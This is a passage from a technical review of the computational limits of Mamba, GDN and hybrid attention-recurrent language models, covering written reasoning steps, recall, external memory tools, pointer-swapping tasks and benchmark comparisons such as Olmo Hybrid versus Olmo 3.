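A model that writes down each link it follows doesn't have to follow the whole chain inside its layers. If the model is given the DEPO cycle D→B, A→C, B→A, C→D and asked which item comes three links after A, it writes C, then D, then B, reading each item back as its next token. To write D, it only has to find the link that starts with C, which is a one-hop question. A 16-hop question becomes 16 one-hop questions, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain.

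Writing out the steps also removes the imprecision that can build up between hops inside the layers. To write a name, the model has to output a specific token, so the next lookup starts from an exact name, although it may be the wrong one.

When a model writes out intermediate steps, the main difficulty shifts from chaining rules to recall. Each step needs a fact from the original input, and a recurrent model's state has to preserve those facts while also taking in the text of the solution. A long solution therefore acts like the filler that lowered the linear models' accuracy in the birth-year test. Errors also still compound, so at 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 independent steps is right 37% of the time.

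### Steps after the input and steps during it

A model usually reads a whole problem before it starts to write. Zubić and colleagues prove that their lower bound for function composition still holds when the model writes intermediate steps after reading the input. In their proof, people in a row each hold one table and pass messages in rounds. After the last round, the final person knows the state of every layer at the end of the input. The written steps depend only on that state and the model's weights, so the final person can compute any number of them without the others sending more.

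Written intermediate steps can still help if the state holds both tables. The model can look up the first result, write it down, and use it for the second lookup. The theorem concerns models whose state is too small to keep what the later steps need.

Steps that the model writes while the input is still arriving are much more powerful. A layer's update cannot depend on the layer's own state, and a written step gets around this by turning the state into a token. Zubić and colleagues prove that a single layer can then carry out any deterministic one-pass algorithm whose memory fits in its state. The layer takes two steps for each input token:

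1. It reads the input token and leaves its state unchanged. Its output is a "thought token" that contains both the input token and a copy of the state.
2. It reads the thought token, which contains everything the algorithm needs for its next move. It multiplies the old state by 0 and writes the algorithm's new memory in its place.

The earlier function composition example starts with the value 2 and has a first table of 3, 1, 4, 2 and a second table of 2, 4, 1, 3. The algorithm stores which entry it needs to find, its position in the table and the value it has found.

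| Input token | Thought token | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| f₁(1) = 3 | 3; seek 2, position 0, found nothing | Seek 2, position 1, found nothing |
| f₁(2) = 1 | 1; seek 2, position 1, found nothing | Seek 2, position 2, found 1 |
| f₁(3) = 4 | 4; seek 2, position 2, found 1 | Seek 2, position 3, found 1 |
| f₁(4) = 2 | 2; seek 2, position 3, found 1 | Seek 1, position 0, found nothing |
| f₂(1) = 2 | 2; seek 1, position 0, found nothing | Seek 1, position 1, found 2 |

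The other three entries of the second table change only the position, and the answer is 2. The nine input tokens, including the starting value, take 18 steps. For tables of 1,000 entries, the three numbers that this version of the algorithm stores take about 30 bits in total, so one layer with two 16-bit numbers is enough for any number of functions.

Early writing also lets several small numbers replace a large one, which is not always possible without it. Only the total number of bits in the state then matters. For example, a layer can count through eight values with three separate bits. To go from 3 to 4, it writes out 011 and then stores 100.

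Conversely, a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and p bits per number is a one-pass algorithm with about dpL bits of memory, plus a counter for its steps. Writing intermediate steps early therefore cannot enlarge this memory. A model that reads a table of 1,000 random entries before the input specifies which one matters still needs about 10,000 bits of memory.

The two-step simulation is an existence proof. Its thought token is a list of numbers that carries the whole state, whereas a language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. Its second step applies whatever function the algorithm requires. Zubić and colleagues do not show that Mamba's simpler formulas can do this or that training would find the weights. The layer must also finish each thought before reading the next input token, which may prevent it from processing the input in parallel. It remains open whether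 function composition needs a thought after every input token or fewer would suffice.

### When the model can read the input again

In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić and colleagues studied how many written steps a single layer needs in a setting that is easier for the model. The task is to apply a function k times in a row, given the function's table of n entries in the input. Before each new step, the model rereads the whole prompt, with the steps written so far placed in front. It has therefore already read which entry to look up when it reaches the table, and it can reread anything its state lost on an earlier pass.

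Even so, they prove that there are chains for which a layer whose state holds d numbers of p bits each needs at least on the order of √(n log n)/(dp) written steps. The proof splits the table between Alice and Bob and uses a function that maps entries in Alice's half to Bob's half and entries in Bob's half to Alice's. To simulate one written step, Alice runs the layer over her half and sends Bob its state, and Bob finishes the pass and replies. R steps therefore take about 2Rdp bits of communication. Known lower bounds on the communication needed for pointer chasing set a minimum for this total, and therefore for R.

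Zubić and colleagues present this growth as a serious drawback of written steps, but the bound is weak in practice. The chains in the proof have about √(n/log n)/100 hops, so they also get longer as the table grows. With the proof's constants, the bound requires more than one step per hop only if the state holds fewer bits than about three table entries. Almost any real state is larger than that, so a model that writes one result per hop would already satisfy the bound.

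The larger drawback is the computation needed to reread the prompt at every step. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a solution of 100 steps, the layer makes about a million updates, compared with about 10,100 if it reads the prompt once. Rereading gives up much of the efficiency that makes state-space models attractive.

### What one search command adds

Most recurrent models read their input only once, so their recall limits what written steps can do. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that written steps make recurrent models with small memories more powerful, under a standard assumption from complexity theory. But a model whose memory grows more slowly than its input cannot return an arbitrary fact from a long input, however many steps it writes. The result covers Mamba, linear attention and classical recurrent networks.

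Some tasks require recall even though they don't appear to. In IsTree, the input lists the connections of a network, and the model has to decide whether the network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. A new connection between points 4 and 9 closes a loop only if earlier connections already join them. A model that reads the list once therefore has to remember which points are joined, and this information grows with the network. Wen and colleagues prove that recurrent models with small memories fail at IsTree even with written steps, while a transformer can solve it by exploring the network and looking up connections.

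They also prove that either of two small additions removes the gap. One is a search command that lets the model write a pattern and receive the matching text from its input. The other is a single transformer layer at the end of the recurrent network. With either one, a recurrent model that writes out its steps can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The search supplies the fact needed for each step, so the recurrent part only has to decide on the next step.

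Wen and colleagues tested this by training Mamba models and transformers of 0.5 to 2 million parameters on networks with 16, 32 and 64 points. Without written steps, neither solved IsTree. With written steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the networks grew. When the models also wrote search queries, all of them were almost perfect. The training examples always spelled out the procedure, so the experiment tests recall and doesn't show whether a model could discover the procedure on its own.

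### Dynamic programming

Many step-by-step solutions use dynamic programming. They fill in a list of intermediate results, each depending on earlier ones. In *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, Ren, Li and Liu (2025) use the example of the longest increasing subsequence, where the model has to find the most numbers it can pick from a list, going left to right, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 13, 32, 12, 39, 84, the written steps are 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. Each step is the length of the longest such selection ending at the corresponding number in the list, and the answer is 4. To get the last step, the model has to compare 84 with every earlier number and use the results for those that are smaller.

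Ren and colleagues prove that Mamba can write a correct solution to any problem of this kind if its size grows in proportion to the length T of the solution. Each token then takes computation proportional to T, so the whole solution takes on the order of T², the same as for a transformer of fixed size. Enlarging Mamba until it can store everything therefore removes its computational advantage. The proof is a construction, so it does not rule out that a smaller Mamba could succeed.

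The saving survives when each written token depends only on the m tokens before it, a property that Ren and colleagues call m-locality. A Mamba model whose size is proportional to m is then enough, and the total computation is proportional to mT. Arithmetic is their main example. With numbers taken modulo 11, a model can write

7 × (7 + 5 + 10) = 7 × (1 + 10) = 7 × 0 = 0

and each line depends only on the line before it. If the lines have up to 100 tokens and the whole solution has 5,000, then mT is 500,000 and T² is 25 million, ignoring constants. Some problems become local if the model writes more. To count the edits that turn one string into another, a model fills in a table row by row, and it can copy both strings in front of every row so that they are always nearby. The longest increasing subsequence is not local, because each step may depend on the entire list.

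Ren and colleagues trained small models on this task with lists of 10, 30, 50 and 70 numbers. The transformers had three layers and 32 to 256 channels. The Mamba models had the same number of channels and about twice as many layers, so they were the same size as the transformers or slightly larger.

When the models had to give the answer directly, Mamba did better than the transformer. When they had to write out the steps, the transformer did better at comparable sizes, and Mamba did worse than it had without them. Writing out the steps is the stricter test, because a model solving a list of 70 numbers must also get 70 intermediate values right, but this requirement applied to both models.

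Ren and colleagues attribute Mamba's decline to its fixed capacity, which they say cannot handle long chains of reasoning. But the sequences were short. A list of 70 numbers with its solution takes fewer than 150 tokens and, at 10 bits per number, contains about 1,400 bits. A state with one 16-bit number for each of 256 channels would hold 4,096 bits. As in the recall tests, the models more likely failed to learn how to store and find the right items.

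The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. The expressions took four to seven steps to evaluate, and neither Mamba nor transformer models learned to answer directly from 51,200 training examples. With written steps, both learned the task to some extent, but Mamba still did worse, even though a small Mamba model can in theory match a transformer on local problems like this one.

An experiment on copying strings of up to 30 letters suggests which part of a Mamba model matters most for this kind of recall. Ren and colleagues started with a model of 135 million parameters (20 layers and 1,024 channels) and halved its size in three ways.

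| Mamba model | Layers | Channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 20 | 1,024 | Learned to copy |
| Fewer layers | 10 | 1,024 | Learned more slowly |
| Fewer channels | 20 | 720 | Learned more slowly still |
| More layers, far fewer channels | 40 | 512 | Did not learn in the examples available |

Removing half the layers from a transformer of similar size hardly changed its performance. Extra layers helped models chain rules without writing out the steps, as the previous section described, but they did not make up for a narrower state when copying.

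### Memory outside the model

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on written steps also applies to tasks with long answers. After a model with fixed memory reads its input, everything it writes depends only on its state at that point and on chance. A state of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, while two 400-digit numbers have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sums, so the model must get most sums wrong however long it reasons. A single call to an external tool does not help, because the tool's reply must pass through the same state.

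Malach and colleagues prove that repeated calls remove the limit, using an external memory that the model reads and writes one cell at a time by moving a pointer. The model can then imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, using the memory as the machine's tape and its own written thoughts to track the machine's state. They also show that for any task a computer can solve, there are training examples that let a simple learner handle problems of any length. But this learner matches strings against its examples and is not a neural network, and the examples have to spell out the algorithm.

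They then trained real networks on written records of such algorithms. The model could move pointers over its input and earlier writing and read the token under each pointer. After training on additions of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while a transformer did not generalize to longer numbers. Without written thoughts, without tools, or with a single tool call, the models generalized little or not at all.

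The table gives results on four other tasks. Each entry is the largest problem on which a model's accuracy was above roughly 5%, followed by its accuracy on that problem. In the logic task, the models had to find the output of a network of AND and OR operations, and they could search for every mention of a name. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between rods.

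| Model | Multiplying by one digit | Multiplying by up to two digits | Logic network | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training problem | 10 digits | 10 digits | 10 nodes | 8 disks |
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
| LSTM and GRU, classical recurrent networks | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Pythia, a transformer | 20 (79%) | 14 (12%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
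| Transformer that attends only to recent tokens | 13 (25%) | 20 (33%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

The tools make these tasks local by supplying each fact just before the model needs it. That explains why recurrent models can solve them, but not why the transformers did so poorly on longer problems. Pythia keeps every token, so lost information cannot explain its poor results. The transformer in the last row has a fixed memory, like Mamba, and it also failed, so a fixed memory alone is not enough for a model to generalize to longer inputs. The Tower of Hanoi is harder for all the models because the solution roughly doubles in length with each disk, from 255 moves for 8 disks to 4,095 for 12. Its results also varied with the random seed, and the table shows the best of ten runs for Mamba and Pythia and the best of three for the others.

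Malach and colleagues also compared Mamba and Pythia on a programming task, using models with 1.4 billion parameters that were pretrained on the same text collection. They fine-tuned both models on about 100,000 records of an automated agent that had to fix a program spread over up to 16 files, in which one variable never reached the function that needed it.

Which architecture did better depended on how the model worked through the problem. When the agent printed every file and then wrote all the corrections at once, Pythia did better, and Mamba failed on large programs. Two other agents alternated between running the code and editing files in small rounds. When the models imitated those agents, Pythia was still ahead on small programs if the records came from a language model, with a success rate above 90%. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba was much more accurate than Pythia.

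### Mamba models trained to reason at length

Since 2025, researchers have also trained large Mamba models on the long written solutions that current reasoning models produce. *M1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers to imitate existing reasoning models, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The hybrid generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of the same size. Given the same amount of time, it was more accurate than transformers that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, because it could write more solutions and choose an answer by vote. Since the hybrid includes attention layers, this result does not test how well a model reasons with only a fixed-size memory.

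PromptCoT-Mamba-7B, from *Scaling Reasoning without Attention* (Zhao, Wu and Kong, 2025), is a purer test because it is built entirely from Mamba-2 layers. Zhao, Wu and Kong started from an existing Mamba model for programming and trained it on 1.88 million problems with full solutions by strong reasoning models. In a second stage, they added about 730,000 harder examples, including 256,000 generated with their own method for writing difficult problems. In testing, the model could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer.

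The table shows percent accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, two years of the AIME (an American school mathematics contest), and recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptCoT-Mamba-7B | 84.6 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| The same model without the second stage | Not tested | 11.7 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
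| S1.1-7B, a transformer | 82.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma3-27B, a transformer | 89.0 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 26.9 |

On MATH, the model scored below Gemma3-27B, which has about four times as many parameters, and 0.4 points below one transformer of its own size, Sky-T1-7B. On the other three tests, it outscored every transformer of its own size in the comparison and narrowly beat Gemma3-27B. This does not show that Mamba-2 reasons better than attention, because the transformers started from different base models and were trained on different data. The second row shows how much the data matters. Without the second stage, the same architecture scored lower than S1.1-7B on all three tests that Zhao and colleagues repeated.

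It does show that a model without attention can write long, correct solutions to difficult problems. This is compatible with the limits on recall because a contest problem is only a few sentences long, so the state has little input to preserve. Many steps in a written solution probably also depend on the few lines just before them, as in the arithmetic example. The results are weaker evidence about problems that require a model to return repeatedly to details of a long document.

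## Models that mix recurrent layers with attention

Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network removes its recall limit, provided the model writes out its steps. Hybrid models in use have more attention layers, usually spread through the network, and often have to answer without writing out steps. Attention should help them recall facts, but it is less clear that combining it with recurrent layers also helps them apply one rule after another. The main theoretical argument that it does concerns a task that requires both recall and rule chaining.

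### Swapping pointers, then looking one up

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues call this task state-based recall. The input lists n bits, then five pointers to positions among the bits, then n swaps of two pointers. The model must report the bit at the first pointer's final position. The same problem arises in code that swaps some variables and then uses one of them to index a list.

Suppose the bits are 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and the pointers a, b, c, d and e start at positions 3, 6, 1, 8 and 4. Three swaps follow.

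| Step | Positions of a, b, c, d, e | Bits at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 6, 1, 8, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Swap a and c | 1, 6, 3, 8, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Swap c and e | 1, 6, 4, 8, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Swap a and b | 6, 1, 4, 8, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Pointer a ends at position 6, which holds a 1. In the reverse order, the same swaps would take a to position 4, which holds a 0.

A model can apply the swaps to the positions and look up one bit at the end, or it can look up all five bits first and apply the swaps to the bits. Recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues can do the swapping, and attention can do the lookup.

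Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of GDN layers with negative eigenvalues and attention layers can solve the task at every length. The hybrid needs a fixed number of layers and switches layer type only once, starting with either type. If attention comes first, the proof assumes that each pointer is written as a row of marks, such as six marks for position 6. If GDN comes first, the pointers can also be written in binary.

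Neither type of layer can do this alone. The proof for transformers relies on the same unproved conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ as the earlier result on five cups, while the proof for recurrent models relies only on counting. Because the bits arrive before the pointers, the recurrent state has to store all n bits. The theorem assumes that the precision of each number grows only with the logarithm of n, but the argument holds for any precision that grows more slowly than n. The counting limit would not apply if the pointers came before the bits.

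Like the earlier theorems, this result is asymptotic. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues trained, one GDN layer has a state of 552,960 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each, so it could in principle hold a string of a million bits.

A second theorem covers nested logical formulas, such as AND OR 0 1 1, which means (0 OR 1) AND 1. A hybrid with a fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of any length if enough blank tokens follow the input. Attention layers use the blank tokens to write the formula as a long list of swaps of five objects, and GDN layers then compose the swaps. This works because a 1986 result shows that every problem in NC¹ can take this form. Under the same assumptions, neither transformers nor recurrent models can evaluate all such formulas, even with the blank tokens. It is unknown whether a hybrid could do so without them. The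 proof does not show that training would find this method, which is very different from evaluating the inner brackets first.

### Small models trained on the task

Merrill and colleagues tested the first theorem with four-layer models that read short pieces of Python-like code. The hybrid had three GDN layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives percent accuracy for each model's best run. Guessing would score about 20% on tracking, which has five possible answers, and 50% on the other two tasks.

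| Model | Tracking, 64 updates | Tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 64 bits | Recall, 128 bits | Both, 32 bits and swaps | Both, 128 bits and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.9 | 23.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 73.8 | 54.3 |
| GDN | 100 | 100 | 83.2 | 67.6 | 100 | 63.7 |
| GDN without negative eigenvalues | 21.5 | 22.3 | 80.1 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 57.4 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
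| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 96.1 | 36.3 | 100 | 100 | 68.8 | 57.0 |

Training on tracking and the combined task used lengths up to 64, so the scores at 128 also measure generalisation to longer inputs. The hybrid was the only model that solved all three tasks at every length. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still had perfect recall but did little better than guessing on the longest combined problems.

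The ranking matches the theory, but the models failed on inputs much too short for the theory to explain the failures. The transformer was correct 51% of the time with four updates and 28% of the time with eight, although a fixed number of layers doesn't prevent a model from tracking so few updates. The GDN model made mistakes with 64 bits, although each of its layers had a state of more than 16,000 numbers. As in the earlier recall tests, the models failed to learn operations that they had enough capacity to perform. In practice, the hybrid may therefore do better because each type of layer easily learns its part of the task.

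### The comparison with Olmo 3

At full scale, Merrill and colleagues compared their hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, attention covers only a window of 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with GDN layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings.

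During pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, and the same prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens. The table gives scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on a different mix of data.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
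|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple-choice science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| MMLU Pro, harder knowledge questions | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reasoning | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepMind's mathematics set | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The comparison after mid-training is less controlled because the hybrid followed the recipe for a larger Olmo 3 model and combined the results of two runs.

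The hybrid also did better on long inputs in RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, most of which involve finding and returning stated items. Merrill and colleagues extended both models to longer inputs with YaRN, which adjusts the positional encoding. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid then scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored 85.0 when they removed its positional encoding instead of using YaRN. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 and the hybrid with YaRN scored 92.8.

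The attention layers are probably essential to these long-context scores. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model of similar size trained on a similar number of tokens, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 0 at 64,000, although its training data was different.

### How much of the gain comes from chaining rules

Swapping pointers has little to do with MMLU, so Merrill and colleagues suggest how the two might be connected. They treat text prediction as a large collection of separate small tasks, a few common and most rare. A model that has the right operation for a task can learn it from few examples. A model without that operation has to approximate the task with something like a lookup table, which takes more parameters and examples. A model with more operations would then learn more tasks from the same text. These would include some that other models could also have learned, because it would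 have parameters left over.

To measure the effect, they trained matched transformers, GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the loss of each architecture with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the uncertainty in either estimate. Taken alone, this difference would let the hybrid reach the same value of the last term with about 43% fewer tokens. The full projection for 7 billion parameters is that a transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.91 to 3.47 and so includes no saving at all.

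They also trained variants of the hybrid, which test the explanation more directly. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on mathematics, code and question-answering text for models of about 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Loss, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| GDN only | 0.677 |
| Three GDN layers to one attention layer | 0.669 |
| The same without negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |
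| One GDN layer to one attention layer | 0.674 |
| Seven GDN layers to one attention layer | 0.675 |
| Three Mamba-2 layers to one attention layer | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.718 |

In the small experiments, the hybrid could not track long sequences of swaps without negative eigenvalues, but here removing them did not increase its loss. At most other sizes the two versions were within 0.01 bits of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. At 370 million parameters, however, the version without negative eigenvalues was worse by 0.029 bits, although a variant that also lacked GDN's output gate was not. Exact tracking of swaps therefore probably explains little of the hybrid's advantage on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They suggest that GDN may help in some other way, such as by stabilizing training, or that GDN without negative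 eigenvalues may still solve some problems that transformers cannot. The Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the GDN hybrid, which fits the theory because Mamba-2 lacks the means to track state, but the two layers also differ in several other ways.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is local mixing. GDN layers contain a short convolution over four tokens, and Olmo 3 has none. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to an 8-billion-parameter transformer and reduced its positional encoding, without adding recurrence. The modified model reached the plain transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, and smaller models needed 25% to 37% fewer. Among linear models without Canon layers, GDN2 outscored GLA5, which lacks the delta rule, at every size. With Canon layers, their averages over 13 benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other.

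Olmo Hybrid's 49% saving is larger than 28%, but the two studies used different data and evaluation methods. Merrill and colleagues did not compare their hybrid with a transformer that had its own convolutions, so it is unknown how much of the saving would remain in that comparison.

The scores also suggest that the hybrid's gains don't come from better chaining. After pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on knowledge questions but behind on code, where tracking variables should help most. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu found that linear models with Canon layers stored about 40% more facts per parameter than transformers in a synthetic test. Storing more facts would help on knowledge questions without any improvement in reasoning. The hybrid's gains on mathematics problems and BIG-Bench Hard are harder to attribute to either knowledge or reasoning, since those tests require both.

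The hybrid did less well when the models had to reason at length in writing. Merrill and colleagues trained it on long written solutions, using nearly the same data as for Olmo 3. The hybrid then scored 80.5 on MMLU, compared with 74.9 for Olmo 3, but it scored lower on the AIME mathematics contest, with 66.2 against 69.6 on the 2024 problems and 55.2 against 57.6 on the 2025 problems. They expect that training data adapted to the hybrid would help.

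Numerical precision may also have contributed. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply with some standard settings for fast text generation. Merrill and colleagues brought them back to a similar level by storing the recurrent state in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. They think small rounding errors compound as the state passes from token to token, and that attention layers avoid this because they do not rewrite what they have stored. In a long written solution, such errors can grow over thousands of steps.

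### Hybrids and latent reasoning

State-based recall requires a sequence of rules in the order they are used, followed by one lookup. The two-hop birth-year question requires two lookups, and the second depends on the first. The theorem does not cover such chains, and there is little evidence that hybrids handle them well.

In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu argues that hybrids with Canon layers could combine deep reasoning with the low compute needs of linear models. The argument rests on separate measurements of the two components. Transformers with Canon layers followed much longer chains than linear models on DEPO, while linear models matched or beat them on several other skills. Allen-Zhu left hybrids out of those tests to compare the basic architectures, so Part 4.1 includes no hybrid results on DEPO.

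For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained hybrids on ordinary text, separately from the 64 matched runs. Some alternated attention and linear layers, some ran both in parallel within a layer, and some combined the two with a learned gate. The share of attention also varied. None of these models reliably answered the two-hop birth-year question. Allen-Zhu reports no scores for them, so we cannot tell whether some mixtures came closer than others.

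These trials do not refute the case for hybrids, since pure transformers, which have more attention than any hybrid, also failed the question in almost every case. They suggest that changing the mixture of layers does not make up for missing training examples. Training a hybrid on DEPO would test whether a model with only a quarter of a transformer's attention layers can chain as many hops.

The proofs about attention give a rough idea of how many hops a mixed model could follow. In a network of 32 layers with one attention layer in every four, only eight layers can look back at the original tokens. If those eight had to do all the lookups, they could still follow up to 127 hops using the doubling method of Sanford and colleagues, provided each link is self-contained. In the harder task of Chen, Peng and Wu, where each lookup also needs information from the question, they could follow about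 seven. The recurrent layers could add lookups, but only for facts kept in their states.

### Hybrids in use, and how their makers chose the mixture

The large hybrids of 2025 and 2026 follow earlier experiments that aimed mainly at speed and recall. Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted to keep Mamba-2's fast text generation while fixing its weakness at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. After testing several mixtures, they built an 8-billion-parameter model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. They trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and it outscored a matched transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average. They predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

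Four attention layers were enough to fix the poor recall of purely recurrent models. Waleffe and colleagues extended their hybrid to inputs of 128,000 tokens, and this version looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, far longer than the purely recurrent models could manage. The hybrid did less well on three sets of questions whose answers draw on several documents, which often requires a model to chain facts.

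NVIDIA's later Nemotron models use the same kind of mixture. The table describes several released models and gives the RULER scores that Merrill and colleagues measured. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Layers with attention | Active parameters | Training tokens | RULER, 8,000 tokens | RULER, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 82.0 | Not tested |
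| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% | 3 of 30 billion | 25 trillion | 95.2 | 85.9 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi DeltaNet | 25% | 3 of 48 billion | 6 trillion | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| Falcon H1 | Mamba-2, in parallel with attention | 100% | 7 billion | 12 trillion | 92.0 | 77.2 |
| Olmo Hybrid | GDN | 25% | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 91.4 | 85.0 |

The scores show that a model can handle 64,000 tokens well with attention in only 15% to 25% of its layers. They cannot be used to rank the hybrid models, because the models differ in training data, size and preparation for long inputs.

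The attention shares in the table are not always comparable, because some developers count feed-forward layers and others do not. The model of Waleffe and colleagues has four attention layers, which are 7% of all its layers but 14% of those that carry information between tokens. If the 8% for Nemotron-H also counts feed-forward layers, its attention share is closer to that of Nemotron 3 Nano than the table suggests.

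Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 combines GDN layers with attention. Like Kimi Linear, it does not use negative eigenvalues, so Alibaba cannot have chosen GDN to track swaps exactly. Models usually mix the two types of layer for efficiency. In Olmo Hybrid's configuration, the state of a GDN layer takes about 1 megabyte at any input length. At 32,768 tokens, an attention layer with a 4,096-token window needs about 16 megabytes and a full attention layer about 128, even when groups of heads share keys and values.

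Based on the results in Parts 4.1 and 4.2, Allen-Zhu argues that linear layers are themselves good at storing knowledge and using very short contexts, while attention is necessary for recalling anything more than a few hundred tokens back. This disputes the common view that attention provides quality and linear layers provide speed. Allen-Zhu doubts that linear layers could replace more than the attention layers limited to a window of a few thousand tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaced layers of that kind and kept those that can attend to the whole input.

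The evidence for any particular ratio of recurrent to attention layers is weaker than the evidence for mixing them. Merrill and colleagues found that three GDN layers to one attention layer gave the most consistent results in their larger test models. At 1 billion parameters, versions with attention in half or an eighth of their layers came within 0.006 bits per byte of the three-to-one version, and all three beat the transformer. But at 600 million parameters, the version with attention in half its layers had a loss of 0.787, compared with 0.781 for the transformer and 0.754 for the three-to-one version. Spreading the attention layers evenly worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle, by 0.003 bits at 1 billion parameters.

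Such losses are a poor guide to how much attention a model needs for recall, and an even poorer one for chains of lookups, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on either. Allen-Zhu proposes varying the share of attention in a hybrid model and measuring how well the model recalls a stated birth year after thousands of tokens of unrelated text.
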